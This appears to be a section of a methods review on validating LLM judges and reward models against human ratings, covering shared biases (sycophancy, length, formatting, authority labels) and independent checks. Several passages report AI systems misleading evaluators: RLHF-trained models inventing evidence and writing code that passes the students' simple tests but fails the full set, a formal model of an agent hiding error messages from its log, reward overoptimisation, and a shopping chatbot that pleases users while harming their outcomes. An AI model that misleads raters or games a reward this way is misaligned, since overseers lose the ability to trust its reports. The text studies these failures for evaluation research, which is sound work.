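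A rubric's wording can also make an LLM judge favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They then trained a small language model on the judge's scores. When the rubric emphasized one of these values instead of suppressing it, the trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A human rater who followed the same rubric might pick up the same preference.

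Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and evaluators the same 100 pairs of responses. One response in each pair agreed excessively with an opinion the user had expressed. People chose that response about half the time, while three LLM judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Since people had no overall preference for it, the judges' bias could not have raised their agreement with people much.

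Reward models chose the sycophantic response about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. If the choices had been unrelated, the two would have disagreed on about 50%. People and an evaluator may therefore favor a cue equally often but in different answers.

### Length

People often prefer longer answers, but it is hard to tell whether they prefer the length itself or the added content. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

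To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, then showed the new pairs to lawyers who had judged the original pairs. Across 300 comparisons, the share in which the lawyers favored the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If the change reversed the advantage of length and affected nothing else, length accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 points. Quality then accounts for the other 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. But the model wrote the longer version as a new document rather than padding the old one, and it may have used the extra space to add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues therefore don't treat the whole effect as bias. The size of the length gap also made little difference in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter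 of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

LLM judges show a similar pattern. The 2026 study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared medical answers to the same question, scored by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Answers twice as long scored .59 higher on the rubric and ranked 1.31 places better. In six-turn conversations, they ranked three places better. Here too, the longer answers may have been more complete.

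Rubrics may be part of the reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of rubric-based training in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that gave credit for the presence of something. Longer responses tended to meet more of those criteria, but not more of the criteria that gave credit for the absence of something. If raters and a judge share such a rubric, length can affect the scores of both even if neither favors length itself.

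Length has a small effect on ordinary human preferences. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, an LLM annotator that followed a principle of preferring longer responses reproduced 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena. If people choose the longer answer 57% of the time, an evaluator chooses it 70% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on .57 × .70 + .43 × .30, or about 53% of pairs, which is only three points above chance.

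### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate, because the same words can appear with or without headings, bold type and lists. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content, one in plain prose and one formatted in Markdown. Two people chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is consistent with no preference. Four of the five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. A judge that always chose the formatted version would have agreed with these people 57% of the time, so even this extreme bias would have added little to agreement.

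Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models both tended to prefer answers rewritten as lists. The reward models contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, but they disagreed with people much more often when the rewritten answers were long or filled with jargon.

The preference for lists that people and evaluators share may be justified when they are judging readability, but it is an error when they are judging accuracy, because a list doesn't make an answer's claims more accurate.

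### Apparent authority

Citations can make an answer look well supported even when the cited sources don't support it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 102 researchers and four LLM judges on the same 12,249 pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers could open the cited sources, but the judges saw only the answers.

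Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature while controlling for others, including length and the amount of unique content. When an answer's advantage in source variety rose by one standard deviation, researchers became 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the judges became 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. A larger total number of citations made researchers 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer. It made one judge, Skywork, 12.8 points less likely to do so and had no significant effect on two others.

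In this dataset, Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, but researchers showed no significant preference for longer or shorter ones. Whether people and evaluators share a cue such as length therefore depends on the raters and the material as well as the evaluator.

Judges also respond to statements about who wrote an answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories. A label might describe the author as an expert or give the year of writing as 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

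They calculated how much more often a judge chose a text when it had the favored label, which they call the verdict shift rate. They also recorded the share of the judge's written explanations that mentioned the label, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. Results for the year of writing were as follows, with positive shifts favoring texts labeled as new:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: label mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: label mentioned |
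|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Another judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the year. Labels that suggested authority also mattered. On factual questions, GPT-4o favored answers labeled as an expert's over answers of unknown origin by 18 points, and answers labeled simply as human by 7, and it mentioned neither label. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found the same order of preference in *The Silent Judge*, an earlier version of the study with two judges.

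A judge's explanations are therefore a poor guide to which cues affect it, and they can also produce false alarms. The author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's explanations on factual questions, although swapping that label shifted its choices by only three points.

The labels Marioriyad and colleagues used were false. If they had been true, it could be reasonable to trust an expert or to prefer recent information on a scientific question, though the year of writing is a weaker reason to prefer a story. The study did not test human raters. In an ordinary validation study, such labels could inflate agreement between the evaluator and human raters only if the raters saw them too.

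### Expectations that affect only the raters

Some influences that distort human ratings are absent from the evaluator's input. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each read a page about a language model and then complete three tasks with it. The page described the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one.

Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description.

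An LLM judge that sees only the finished work can't respond to the description, so the expectations the description creates would lower the judge's agreement with people's labels and make it look worse than it is.

A model's reputation would bias the judge as well as the human labelers if the judge's prompt named the model and the name swayed the judge, as the label "expert" swayed judges. Hiding the model's identity from both the labelers and the judge prevents this. Morabito and colleagues measured general impressions of a model after a whole session, so reputation may affect labels for individual answers differently.

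### Paired edits

The most direct way to measure the effect of a shared cue is a paired-edit experiment. Researchers make two versions of each answer that differ only in that cue, such as a confident and a hesitant version with the same claims. People and the evaluator each score both versions, and the average difference between the two versions' scores is the effect of the cue.

In the earlier example, where half of an agreement of .60 was spurious, increasing the cue by one standard deviation in such an experiment would raise the evaluator's score by .6 standard deviations and people's ratings by .5. The product of these two effects, .30, is the shared-source part of their correlation. This calculation assumes that the cue is unrelated to the target quality among ordinary answers and has the same effect on all of them.

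The standard deviation in this calculation describes how much the cue varies among ordinary answers. If the edited versions differ by three standard deviations, researchers have to divide the effects by three, assuming the effects are proportional to the size of the edit. Otherwise, an exaggerated edit makes a cue look more important than it is in practice. The finding that judges chose highly sycophantic responses 75 to 85% of the time therefore needs this adjustment before it goes into the formula.

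Hou and colleagues report effects per standard deviation, which allows a rough estimate of how much each cue contributes to agreement between researchers and judges. However, the effects come from statistical control rather than from editing the answers. A choice between two equally likely answers has a standard deviation of about .5. For the variety of sources, an effect of 1.8 percentage points on researchers is therefore .036 standard deviations, and an effect of 7.5 points on a judge is .15. Their product is about .005. For the number of citations, the product for researchers and Skywork is .07 × .256, or about .02. Neither cue can explain much of the agreement between these researchers and judges.

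It is hard to keep the content fixed, because a language model that rewrites an answer to add a cue may also change the vocabulary or correct a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE to reduce this problem. A language model rewrites the original answer to add the cue, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions, so that both contain the side effects of rewriting.

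Even so, some edits changed the substance. In one example of added length, the short answer says exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A person who preferred it might have valued the extra information. Another edit, making an answer vaguer, necessarily removes information.

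Researchers should also check that an edit produces the intended cue and little else. When Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate their answers, the simpler ones also seemed less assertive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote user messages that each applied one kind of pressure, such as flattery or an appeal to social authority. Two automated judges both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of a sample, but agreed it was dominant in only 23.3%.

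Bharadwaj and colleagues edited five cues: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, the cues correlated at −.12 with people's choices and at +.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The product of these averages is about −.04, so a typical cue in the set would slightly reduce agreement. But cues differ, and lists correlated positively with the choices of both people and reward models, so researchers need to calculate the product for each cue separately.

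### Samples balanced on a cue

It takes less work to choose answers so that the cue can't help the evaluator agree with people, for example by comparing answers that are alike on the cue. For their factual questions, Marioriyad and colleagues paired answers whose lengths were within about 20% of each other, so length could explain little of a judge's choice.

In the running example, people and the evaluator would correlate at about .43 on answers that all had the same level of the cue. This is higher than the .30 that comes from the target quality in ordinary answers, because a cue that doesn't vary no longer causes errors in either score. The evaluator's true validity rises from .50 to .625 and the human label's rises from .60 to .69, and the product of the two is .43. A matched sample therefore shows how well the evaluator works when the cue doesn't vary, and the evaluator can do worse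 on ordinary outputs.

For preference pairs, researchers often balance the labels instead, for example by selecting pairs so that people preferred the longer response in half of them. An evaluator that always chose the longer response would then be 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) checks each dataset for balance by reporting the average length and number of hedging words in chosen and rejected responses, and how often the chosen response has more of each. In one training set that failed this check, the responses marked as better were the politer ones, but they were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedges. The correlation between a reward model's preference and the difference in hedging rose from .07 to .26 after the model was trained on these pairs. If a study used similar pairs for validation, an evaluator that prefers hedges could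 appear to prefer politeness.

Balancing the labels by length does not correct the wrong ones. Suppose people preferred the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and in 15 of those 60 the longer response was worse. A researcher can balance the set by discarding 20 of the 60 at random, but about 10 of the remaining 40 will still have the wrong label. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the raters on those pairs will still be scored as correct.

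If researchers know which answers are correct, they can balance the cue against correctness instead, using equal numbers of long correct, short correct, long incorrect and short incorrect answers. Length then provides no information about correctness, and any tendency to approve long answers shows up as false approvals of long incorrect answers and false rejections of short correct ones. Moon and colleagues used this design in their experiment, with the added comment as the cue instead of length.

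### Statistical control

Researchers who already have scores and labels for a set of answers can adjust for a cue statistically. The partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among answers with the same level of the cue. For an evaluator's score J, a human label H and a cue S, it is

$$r_{JH\cdot S} = \frac{r_{JH} - r_{JS}\,r_{HS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JS}^2)(1-r_{HS}^2)}}$$

In the running example, the evaluator's score correlates with the human label at .60, and the cue correlates with the score at .6 and with the label at .5. The partial correlation between score and label, controlling for the cue, is (.60 − .30)/√(.64 × .75), or .43, the same as in the matched sample.

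Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, used this method on 300 answers scored by nine people and two LLM judges. People gave slightly higher scores to longer answers (a correlation of .159). One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, did too (.091), and controlling for length lowered its agreement with people from .275 to .265. The other judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave slightly lower scores to longer answers (−.108). This difference had reduced its agreement with people, which rose from .340 to .364 after controlling for length. Length may matter more in other datasets, since these answers came from a very small model and half were 77 characters or shorter.

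Control works only as well as the measurement of the cue. If researchers measure it with random error, the measured cue has weaker correlations with both scores, and the adjustment removes too little. With a reliability of .5, the two correlations in the example shrink to .42 and .35, and the partial correlation is .53 instead of .43:

| Reliability of the cue's measurement | Agreement after control |
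|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | .43 |
| .8 | .48 |
| .5 | .53 |
| 0 (pure noise) | .60 |

A researcher using the poor measure might conclude that the cue explains little of the agreement when it actually explains half. Words can be counted exactly, but people may be responding to how thorough an answer seems, which a word count captures only roughly. Tone is even harder to measure. One of the stand-ins Hosking and colleagues used for assertiveness was a program trained to detect positive and negative sentiment in tweets.

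Cues also tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes on 116 models from a French website where users compare AI answers. The estimated association between lists and winning votes was 16.8% when lists were considered alone, but 6.6% when the analysis also included bold type, headers, emoji and code blocks. A study that measures only lists would therefore attribute much of the effect of other formatting to lists.

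Controlling for one cue does not necessarily remove the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be linked to length when developers try to remove length bias from a reward model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists many other cues, including word and sentence counts, italics, bold type, headers and positive sentiment.

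In *What Wins a Vote?*, controlling for formatting had little effect on the overall ranking of models, and ratings before and after the adjustment correlated at .985. But the ratings of 75% of the models changed by a statistically significant amount, and some models changed rank. A high correlation between controlled and uncontrolled rankings therefore doesn't mean that a cue is harmless for comparing two particular models, and still less for judging single answers.

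### When control removes valid agreement

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favor more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. If longer answers are more complete and completeness is part of the quality being measured, some of the agreement that length produces between evaluators and human labels is valid.

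Controlling for length can lower the agreement between people and an evaluator even when neither has a length bias. Suppose that both respond only to quality, and that quality correlates at .7 with people's ratings and at .8 with the evaluator's scores, so that the ratings and scores correlate at .56. Suppose also that length correlates with quality at .6, because complete answers take more words. Length will then correlate at .42 with people's ratings and at .48 with the evaluator's scores. Controlling for it lowers the agreement from .56 to .45, although all of the original agreement came from quality.

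In the earlier case of a judge and a human who both relied on worked examples, controlling for the presence of an example would reduce their agreement from .64 to zero. The judge would then look worthless, although its true validity was .48.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study of two methods for removing length bias from reward models, one that balanced the training data and one that separated length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered the models' accuracy on human preferences. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Because accuracy here means agreement with people, the models may have lost information about quality, a bias they shared with the annotators, or both.

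Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained reward models on extra examples in which the response with an unwanted feature was the worse one. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the training pushed them below the human level. If the human preference for sycophantic responses is an error, a reward model without that preference may be more valid even though it agrees with people less.

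Paired edits, which change one surface feature of an answer and leave the rest alone, can help researchers decide whether to control for that feature. Suppose longer answers tend to score higher, but adding empty sentences changes neither the evaluator's scores nor people's ratings. The evaluator and people are then probably both responding to what longer answers contain, and controlling for length would remove valid agreement. If padding raises both scores and ratings, at least part of the agreement is spurious. Multiplying the two effects estimates the part that comes from length itself, excluding the useful detail that longer answers often include.

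## Checking evaluators against facts the raters did not have

Paired edits and statistical control work only for cues that researchers have thought to measure. A more general check is to compare the evaluator with an independent criterion, one whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's. Researchers can often build such a criterion from information that neither the ordinary raters nor the evaluator used. In the backup example, someone could run the tool and see whether the files it writes are encrypted. The result doesn't depend on how fluent the answer is, so responding to fluency doesn't make a judge agree with it more often.

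### Where independent information comes from

For computer programs, researchers can run the code on unit tests, each of which compares the program's output for one input with the correct output. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs, but not that the code is readable or secure, or that it handles untested cases. The tests can also share errors with the evaluator, for example if a language model wrote them from an ambiguous problem description and the evaluator misinterprets that description in the same way.

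Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter because they verify every step of a formal proof. The weak point is the translation into formal language. If the translation changes the statement, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a judge that reads only the informal version may miss the error.

When no program can check an answer, experts can spend more time on it and use reference works or software. They can assess things that tests can't, such as whether a contract protects a client. But they may share professional misconceptions that appear in the texts the evaluator learned from, and their tools can introduce other shared errors. An expert who relies on the same misleading web page as the evaluator will make the same mistake. In the labeling for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data for reward models, the guideline for human annotators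 covered the use of web search and language models. LLM annotators followed the same guideline, and some of them could also search.

Researchers can also give the person checking an answer a document that ordinary raters did not see, such as a patient's record or the full log of an AI agent's actions. China's 2021 policy was the decisive document for the tutoring pitch that two of the judges in the study by Song and colleagues scored above 9. But a document settles only the claims it covers, and a reader can overlook the relevant passage. If the evaluator learned from the same document in training, the evaluator and the person checking will both repeat any errors in it.

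Another option is to plant errors and keep a record of them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one by hand. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt was right 63% of the time, or 81% with a tool that checked each claim by web search. With a more elaborate prompt, the tool made little difference (78% without it and 80% with it).

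Knowing the raters' accuracy allows the earlier check for shared errors. If raters choose correctly 77% of the time, a judge that agrees with them on 85% of the same choices must share some of their mistakes. However, the record lists only the planted errors, so it would miss any mistakes GPT-4o mini made on its own in the other answer.

Zhu's science answers were built from prepared sentences, so there was a similar record of which points each answer contained. The judge's errors were almost all lenient. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Comparing the judge with equally lenient human raters would not have revealed this.

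Later outcomes are often closest to what people want from an answer. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and the study compared those scores with reviews of the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

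| Score | AI-generated ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the experts' (6.00 against 4.83). After the ideas were executed, reviewers rated the AI's lower (4.13 against 4.78), though that difference was not statistically significant. An automated judge that matched the first set of scores would also have overestimated how effective the AI's ideas would be.

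Outcomes have weaknesses too. They depend on luck and on the skill of whoever carries out the idea, and they exist only for ideas that someone tries. In this study, people also supplied the second set of scores, so a taste for certain topics could have affected both sets.

### Labeling the same outputs twice

If an evaluator does worse on tasks with an independent criterion than on tasks with ordinary labels, the tasks themselves may explain the difference. The strongest design therefore has two groups of raters answer the same question about the same outputs, one under ordinary conditions and the other with extra information. Researchers then compare the evaluator's agreement with each group's labels. They assign raters to the groups at random so that the groups differ in information and not in skill.

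With yes-or-no labels, agreement can change only on outputs whose label the extra information reverses. Suppose a judge agrees with the ordinary labels on 90 of 100 answers, and the informed raters reverse 14 of those 100 labels. If the judge sided with the ordinary raters on 12 of the 14, it agrees with the informed labels on only 80 answers. It was right on 78 of the 86 answers that the ordinary raters got right, but on only 2 of the 14 that they got wrong. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, its accuracy should be about the same on both groups. Researchers should make this comparison separately for correct and incorrect answers, because a lenient judge does worse on incorrect ones even if its errors are unrelated to the raters'.

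This reading assumes that the informed labels are right. If an informed rater reverses a correct label by mistake, a judge that agreed with the original label will seem to share an error when it was right. A second informed rater should therefore recheck the reversed labels and a random sample of the others, because rechecking only the reversed labels would catch mistakes that count against the judge and miss those that favor it.

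With correlations, noise in the new labels can produce a fall by itself. The following table returns to the three explanations for an agreement of .60 and assumes that the extra information removes the shared influence from the labels. The last two columns differ in how strongly the informed labels correlate with the target quality:

| Evaluator | Ordinary labels | Accurate informed labels (.90) | Noisy informed labels (.50) |
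|---|---|---|---|
| Half of agreement spurious | .60 | .45 | .25 |
| Entirely valid | .60 | .68 | .38 |
| Entirely spurious | .60 | 0 | 0 |

Accurate informed labels separate the three cases. With noisy informed labels, agreement falls even for the entirely valid evaluator, so researchers have to measure how reliable each set of labels is. If two informed raters label every answer independently, their noisy labels will correlate at only .25. Dividing each agreement figure by its noise ceiling then gives .75 under both conditions for the valid evaluator, while the figure for the half-spurious evaluator falls from .77 to .50. Researchers have to estimate both reliabilities on the same answers, because reliability depends heavily on how much the answers differ, as Zhu's simulations showed.

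Steady or rising agreement doesn't rule out shared error, because better labels also raise the valid part of the agreement. Suppose an evaluator has a validity of .70 and a dependence of .30 on the shared influence. With the ordinary labels from the half-spurious case, its agreement is .42 + .15 = .57, of which .15 is spurious. With accurate informed labels, its agreement still rises to .63.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave extra information to the evaluators instead of the raters, which tests something different. The evaluators were LLM judges assessing whether AI agents had leaked private information. As the judges received more human annotations of reference responses, their average kappa with the researchers' own labels on 30 items rose from .45 to .54 and then to .59. The annotations may have helped the judges notice real leaks, or they may have taught the judges a view of privacy that the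 annotators and researchers happened to share. Only a criterion from outside the project could distinguish between these explanations.

### Training on human approval

Training a model on human approval can widen the gap between ordinary labels and the facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

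In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The independent criterion was a set of unit tests, 34 per problem on average. The students typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests in the set. For the question task, they used reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and another on people's verdicts about similar arguments.

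Training made people approve more of the models' outputs but barely improved correctness:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

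The last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means its wrong outputs became more convincing. Carelessness by the students doesn't explain the rise, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Some of those programs were harder to read and passed every test the students wrote but failed many in the full set. In the question task, the trained models invented evidence or selected quotations that favored the wrong answer.

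In the programming task, the two-test reward correlated with the students' ratings at .59, close to the .63 correlation between one student's ratings and another's. Actual correctness correlated with the ratings at only .49. In an ordinary validation study, a perfect judge of correctness would therefore have scored lower than the two-test reward, because the students also tended to check programs by running a few simple tests.

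Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. They found in the code for the question task that the reward models were not given the passage and could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable.

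Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer declined as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study or the programming experiment, where truncation affected about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluators also have limited information.

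The criticism weakens the claim that standard training methods produce misleading models, and the effect in practice may be much smaller. It doesn't affect the finding that people approved many wrong answers, and more of them after this training. It also supports the general argument about shared information, because the model learned to answer correctly only when both it and the reward model had the evidence.

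### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time doesn't help if the evidence never reaches the rater. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this problem mathematically. One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. In their model, the rater considers everything that could have produced the log and scores it by the expected value:

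$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what really happened, $O(s)$ is the log it produced, $B$ is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events $s'$, and $G$ is its true value.

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, and not attempting the installation is worth 0 (these values are invented). A rater who sees no error message, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid one and a 90% chance that it didn't attempt the installation, will score the log at 0.10 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore scores better than showing it, although the result is worse. A rater who put the chance of a hidden error at 90% would score the same log at −5.4, which is worse than the score for showing the error.

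Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such scores produces an agent that behaves suboptimally, that agent must differ from an optimal one in at least one of two ways. It may make raters overestimate its work more (deceptive inflation), or it may do worse work to keep raters from underestimating it (overjustification). An overjustifying agent might, for example, produce a long, detailed log to prove that a routine installation succeeded, even though the user didn't want to read it. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

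Even if developers knew exactly what raters believed, the raters' feedback could leave the true values uncertain. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two cases from the raters' choices. Having more raters read the same log can't separate the two values. An LLM judge trained on the log could agree with the raters perfectly and still approve every hidden failure, whereas opening the installed program would reveal the failure.

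### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the ideal of labeling the same outputs twice. Two hundred participants used a chatbot to help them shop for a product with a required feature, such as an 8K screen. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

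One chatbot had learned from immediate feedback and the other from feedback given after a simulated outcome:

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility came from the product data. It was −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. An evaluator that reproduced the first ratings would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot.

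Random noise is unlikely to explain the drop, because noise can weaken a correlation but wouldn't lower one chatbot's average by more than a point and leave the other's unchanged. However, the extra information told buyers only whether the product met one requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new.

A language model simulated the outcomes used in training. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do little harm in training because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its advice. Simulated outcomes are a weaker criterion than real ones for validating an LLM judge, since the simulator and the judge may be wrong about the world in the same ways.

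### Benchmarks that test for correctness

Some benchmarks include independent criteria. Norman and colleagues used one of them, JudgeBench, to test judges on correctness. RewardBench 2 similarly tests reward models in categories such as mathematics, though it also covers qualities that are harder to verify, such as safety.

The best judges now do well on such tests. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of .88 on JudgeBench but only .49 with the human preferences in MT-Bench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th of 21 on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third to 13th. Across all the judges, the two rankings correlate at about .50. Chance probably contributed to these changes in rank, since neighboring judges on MT-Bench differed by only 0.6 points of kappa on average. The comparison also used different items for each kind of label, so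 it can't show how many errors a judge shares with people.

A judge can match correctness labels without checking correctness. Findeis and colleagues also built pairs from hard programming and mathematics problems, taking the correct solution from the original dataset and the incorrect one from a GPT-4 model. A judge could score well by recognizing which solution a language model had written. Having the same model write both solutions would remove that cue.

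### Selecting outputs by score

Developers often validate an evaluator because they intend to select outputs with it or train on its scores. A further test is to do the selection and measure whether an independent criterion improves. Suppose a system generates four answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 1.03 standard deviations above average on that score. In the linear model used earlier, the expected gain in another measure is 1.03 times its correlation with the evaluator's score:

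| Evaluator | Gain in human ratings | Gain in target quality |
|---|---|---|
| Half of agreement spurious | .62 | .51 |
| Entirely valid | .62 | .77 |
| Entirely spurious | .62 | 0 |

Checking the selected answers with ordinary raters would give the same encouraging result in all three cases.

In this model, stronger selection never lowers quality, but in practice it can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized outputs against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. This pattern is called reward overoptimization. The experiment measured how far the smaller models departed from the large one, but it could not detect errors in the large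 model, whose scores were correct by definition.

An outside criterion can reveal errors that evaluators and human raters share. In simulated shopping conversations, Liang and colleagues found that satisfaction ratings rose steadily as a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, while true utility fell below zero.

Selection can also fail because the evaluator's agreement comes mostly from differences between questions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate responses each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at .47 overall but at only .27 among responses to the same prompt. To measure the benefit of selection, Landesberg calculated the recovery rate:

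$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21%, which means that choosing by its scores achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement.

Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. Given these shares, only about .06 of the overall correlation of .47 comes from differences among responses to the same prompt. The rest reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help anyone choose among responses to a single prompt. Coarse scores made the problem worse, because the judge gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

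Asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% in a test with pairs, but the advantage did not hold up in a stricter test with four candidates. Results also depend on how hard the candidates are to tell apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately poor response to each set, the overall correlation rose to .82, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. A selection test should therefore use candidates as similar to one another as those the system will produce.

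Landesberg's main reference scores came from an earlier dataset and are only a proxy for quality. If they contain errors that the judge shares, even the 21% is too high. Landesberg also found the gap between overall and within-prompt agreement on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers, so errors in the reference scores can't fully explain it.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most of these criteria come from tasks with definite answers, but people mostly use evaluators for tasks that don't have them. A judge that recognizes a correct proof may still judge essays poorly. The modest correlation between rankings on JudgeBench and MT-Bench gives this objection some support.

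Shared error could be smaller or larger on open-ended tasks. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues worked on problems that were hard to check in a few minutes, so their error rates may overstate those for simple requests. But an automated judge can often check a mathematics answer by solving the problem. It can't check a business plan this way, so it may rely more on the cues that also influence people.

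Many open-ended outputs contain parts that researchers can check. The tutoring pitch had no single correct version, but whether the law allowed the business and whether its revenue figures added up were matters of fact. Researchers can test the evaluator on such claims, or plant errors in essays and reports to see whether it catches them. These tests cover only factual quality, so an evaluator could pass them and still misjudge how coherent an argument is.

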